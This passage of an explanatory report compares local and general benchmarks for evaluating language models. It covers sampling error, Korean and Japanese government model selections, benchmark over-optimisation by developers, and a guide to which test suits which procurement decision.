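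A rich country can afford to develop local tests. South Korea has committed 2.4 billion won, about $1.7 million, to evaluation data that reflect its culture and social values, according to the American Ceramic Society Bulletin's *AI with national nuances*. But institutions in China, India, Germany, Britain and the United States produced at least 40% of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues examined, and only 3.8% of the material concerned law. If buyers gave up general tests now, many countries would have no usable test.

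Small local tests also give imprecise scores. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has 224 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of 6.5 points. On the 2,800 translated MMLU questions in the same study, the margin is under 2 points. This noise may be one reason the Estonian part agreed less well with translated MMLU than the 534-question Lithuanian part did.

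Native tests from different countries can't show which language a model is weakest in. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that an exam collection might test German with driving-licence questions and French with something else. If a model scores 85% in German and 65% in French, the French exam may simply be harder. Comparing languages requires asking the same questions in each, and the correct answers must not depend on culture.

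Careful adaptation of general tests helps with this. *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes 9,396 Korean questions adapted from established English tests of science, arithmetic, common sense and other skills, with translations reviewed by experts. Seo (2026) reports in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* that American and Chinese models were among those tested, and that a foreign model had the top score in all seven areas. The best foreign model led the best Korean one by 3.7 points on basic science and by 23.6 on common sense and context. These tests measure skills exercised in Korean, so a Korean model could trail on all of them and still know more Korean law.

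### Training to the test

If buyers judged models by one local test, developers would have a reason to train for that test. Legal and religious rules are easy to train on because they are finite and often public. The small model that won the 2025 inheritance competition after fine-tuning on inheritance questions might be unable to answer questions about divorce or tenancy. Some of this training is useful, since the model does learn the law that the test covers. The harm comes when a buyer takes the score as evidence about subjects that the test left out.

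Developers can train for general tests too, and public ones have been available for years. Using several tests makes this easier to notice. In South Korea's competition to develop national AI models, LG AI Research had the highest benchmark score in the first round, 33.6 out of 40, but came last of four on an international index in the second. Seo (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, quotes a ministry official who said that the evaluation also considers whether a model is over-optimised for particular tests. LG's fall is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof of over-optimisation, because both the tests and the models had changed between rounds.

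### How governments and developers use local tests

Singapore's government has gone furthest in presenting local testing as a public need. SG-LegalClarify, its test of Singapore law, is the first product of a collaboration with the company Scale AI. Sehwag, writing for Scale, argues that governments must be able to check models against their own laws because good international scores may not carry over. Scale sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the results give the argument some support. The 19 models met an average of 53.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search and 63.0% with it. Even with search, they met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the right legal rule, a weakness in their knowledge of Singapore law that general scores could not have revealed.

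Japan uses both general and local tests to choose models for its civil servants. The country's Digital Agency required Japanese developers to submit results on standard benchmarks alongside those of major foreign models, according to *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026). In an online session, it then gave each company's model a different random selection of 50 secret questions. One sample question is about the types of appeal under Japan's administrative review law. Another is about the main points of a 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which doesn't exist.

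Keeping the questions secret makes it hard to train for the test, but the test is better suited to screening models than ranking them, because 50 questions leave a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points and one company may get harder questions than another. Another category covers Japanese history, values and the government's official views. Questions about those views test whether a model knows the government's position, but marking it down for mentioning criticism would test whether it agrees. The UAE's AI in the Ring index has the same problem.

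In *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, the Digital Agency then describes a practical trial in which officials compare answers from three Japanese models with answers from models already in use, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Those already in use include two foreign models, Claude and Amazon Nova, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). The tests were due to run from September to November 2026, and the agency will use the results when it considers what to buy next year. Officials can judge whether a draft letter is usable. As in Estonia, though, they may prefer a well-written answer to a correct one, so the agency will still need a test with an answer key.

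South Korea's competition shows how much the weight of each test matters. In the second round, the international index counted for 25 points out of 100, a Korean benchmark from a state agency for 15, expert scores for 35 and user scores for 25. Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that the start-up Motif Technologies led the index with 47, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31), but was eliminated. Kim (2026) gives the final totals as 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif.

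The result does not show that a local test overruled a general one. Motif also did worse than its rivals with the experts and users, and a vice-minister said that its relatively low usability score appeared to be the reason. The Korean benchmark covers safety and overall performance as well as knowledge of Korea, and it may have had little influence. If the ministry converted the index proportionally, Motif's lead of 16 index points over LG was worth 4 of the 100 points. That equals the gap between the highest and lowest of the four combined benchmark scores, so the Korean benchmark may hardly have separated the teams. The ministry plans to pick two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, and the benchmark could have more effect then.

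Developers also tend to add local tests without dropping general ones. Skorobogat and colleagues note that reports on leading models use INCLUDE as well as translated MMLU and mathematics tests. OpenAI built IndQA to guide its own work on Indian languages. In Japan, the Swallow LLM leaderboard charts Japanese and English tasks separately, and added a test of Japan-specific knowledge in October 2025. Separate charts let readers see whether a model is weak in general or only on Japan.

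### Which test to use for which decision

The choice depends on what somebody will do with the score.

| Decision | Test to use |
|---|---|
| Draw up a shortlist from dozens of models | An existing general test, translated if necessary |
| Let a chatbot answer questions on national law or religious rules without staff checking | A local test, with a separate score for each subject |
| Choose between two similar models for local advice | A local test with several hundred questions, given to both models |
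| Find out whether a model works worse in Persian than in German | The same culture-agnostic questions in both languages |
| Check whether training on local text helped | Both, since one score can rise while the other falls |
| Judge how well a model writes Persian | Ratings by native speakers |

A general test is good enough for shortlisting models, where a mistake only means including a slightly weaker one, but a local test is necessary when the decision depends on how often the answers are right in one place. If no local test exists, an advice service will learn more about its legal answers from 150 questions checked by local lawyers than from thousands of translated ones.

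A report that uses both local and general tests should never average their scores, because a high general score would hide a low local one. It should give each score with the number of questions, how many of them need local knowledge, the margin of error, the chance level and the test date. For GPT-4.1, such a report would list the scores for Iranian law, religious rules and translated MMLU-Pro separately.

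The Iranian advice service should choose its pass mark before it sees any scores. Suppose it requires a chatbot to get at least 90% of ordinary legal questions right before it can answer callers unchecked. A score of exactly 90% on the service's 150 law questions wouldn't be enough, since the true rate could well be 85%. The chatbot would have to get at least 143 of the 150 right for the whole 95% Wilson interval to lie above 90%.
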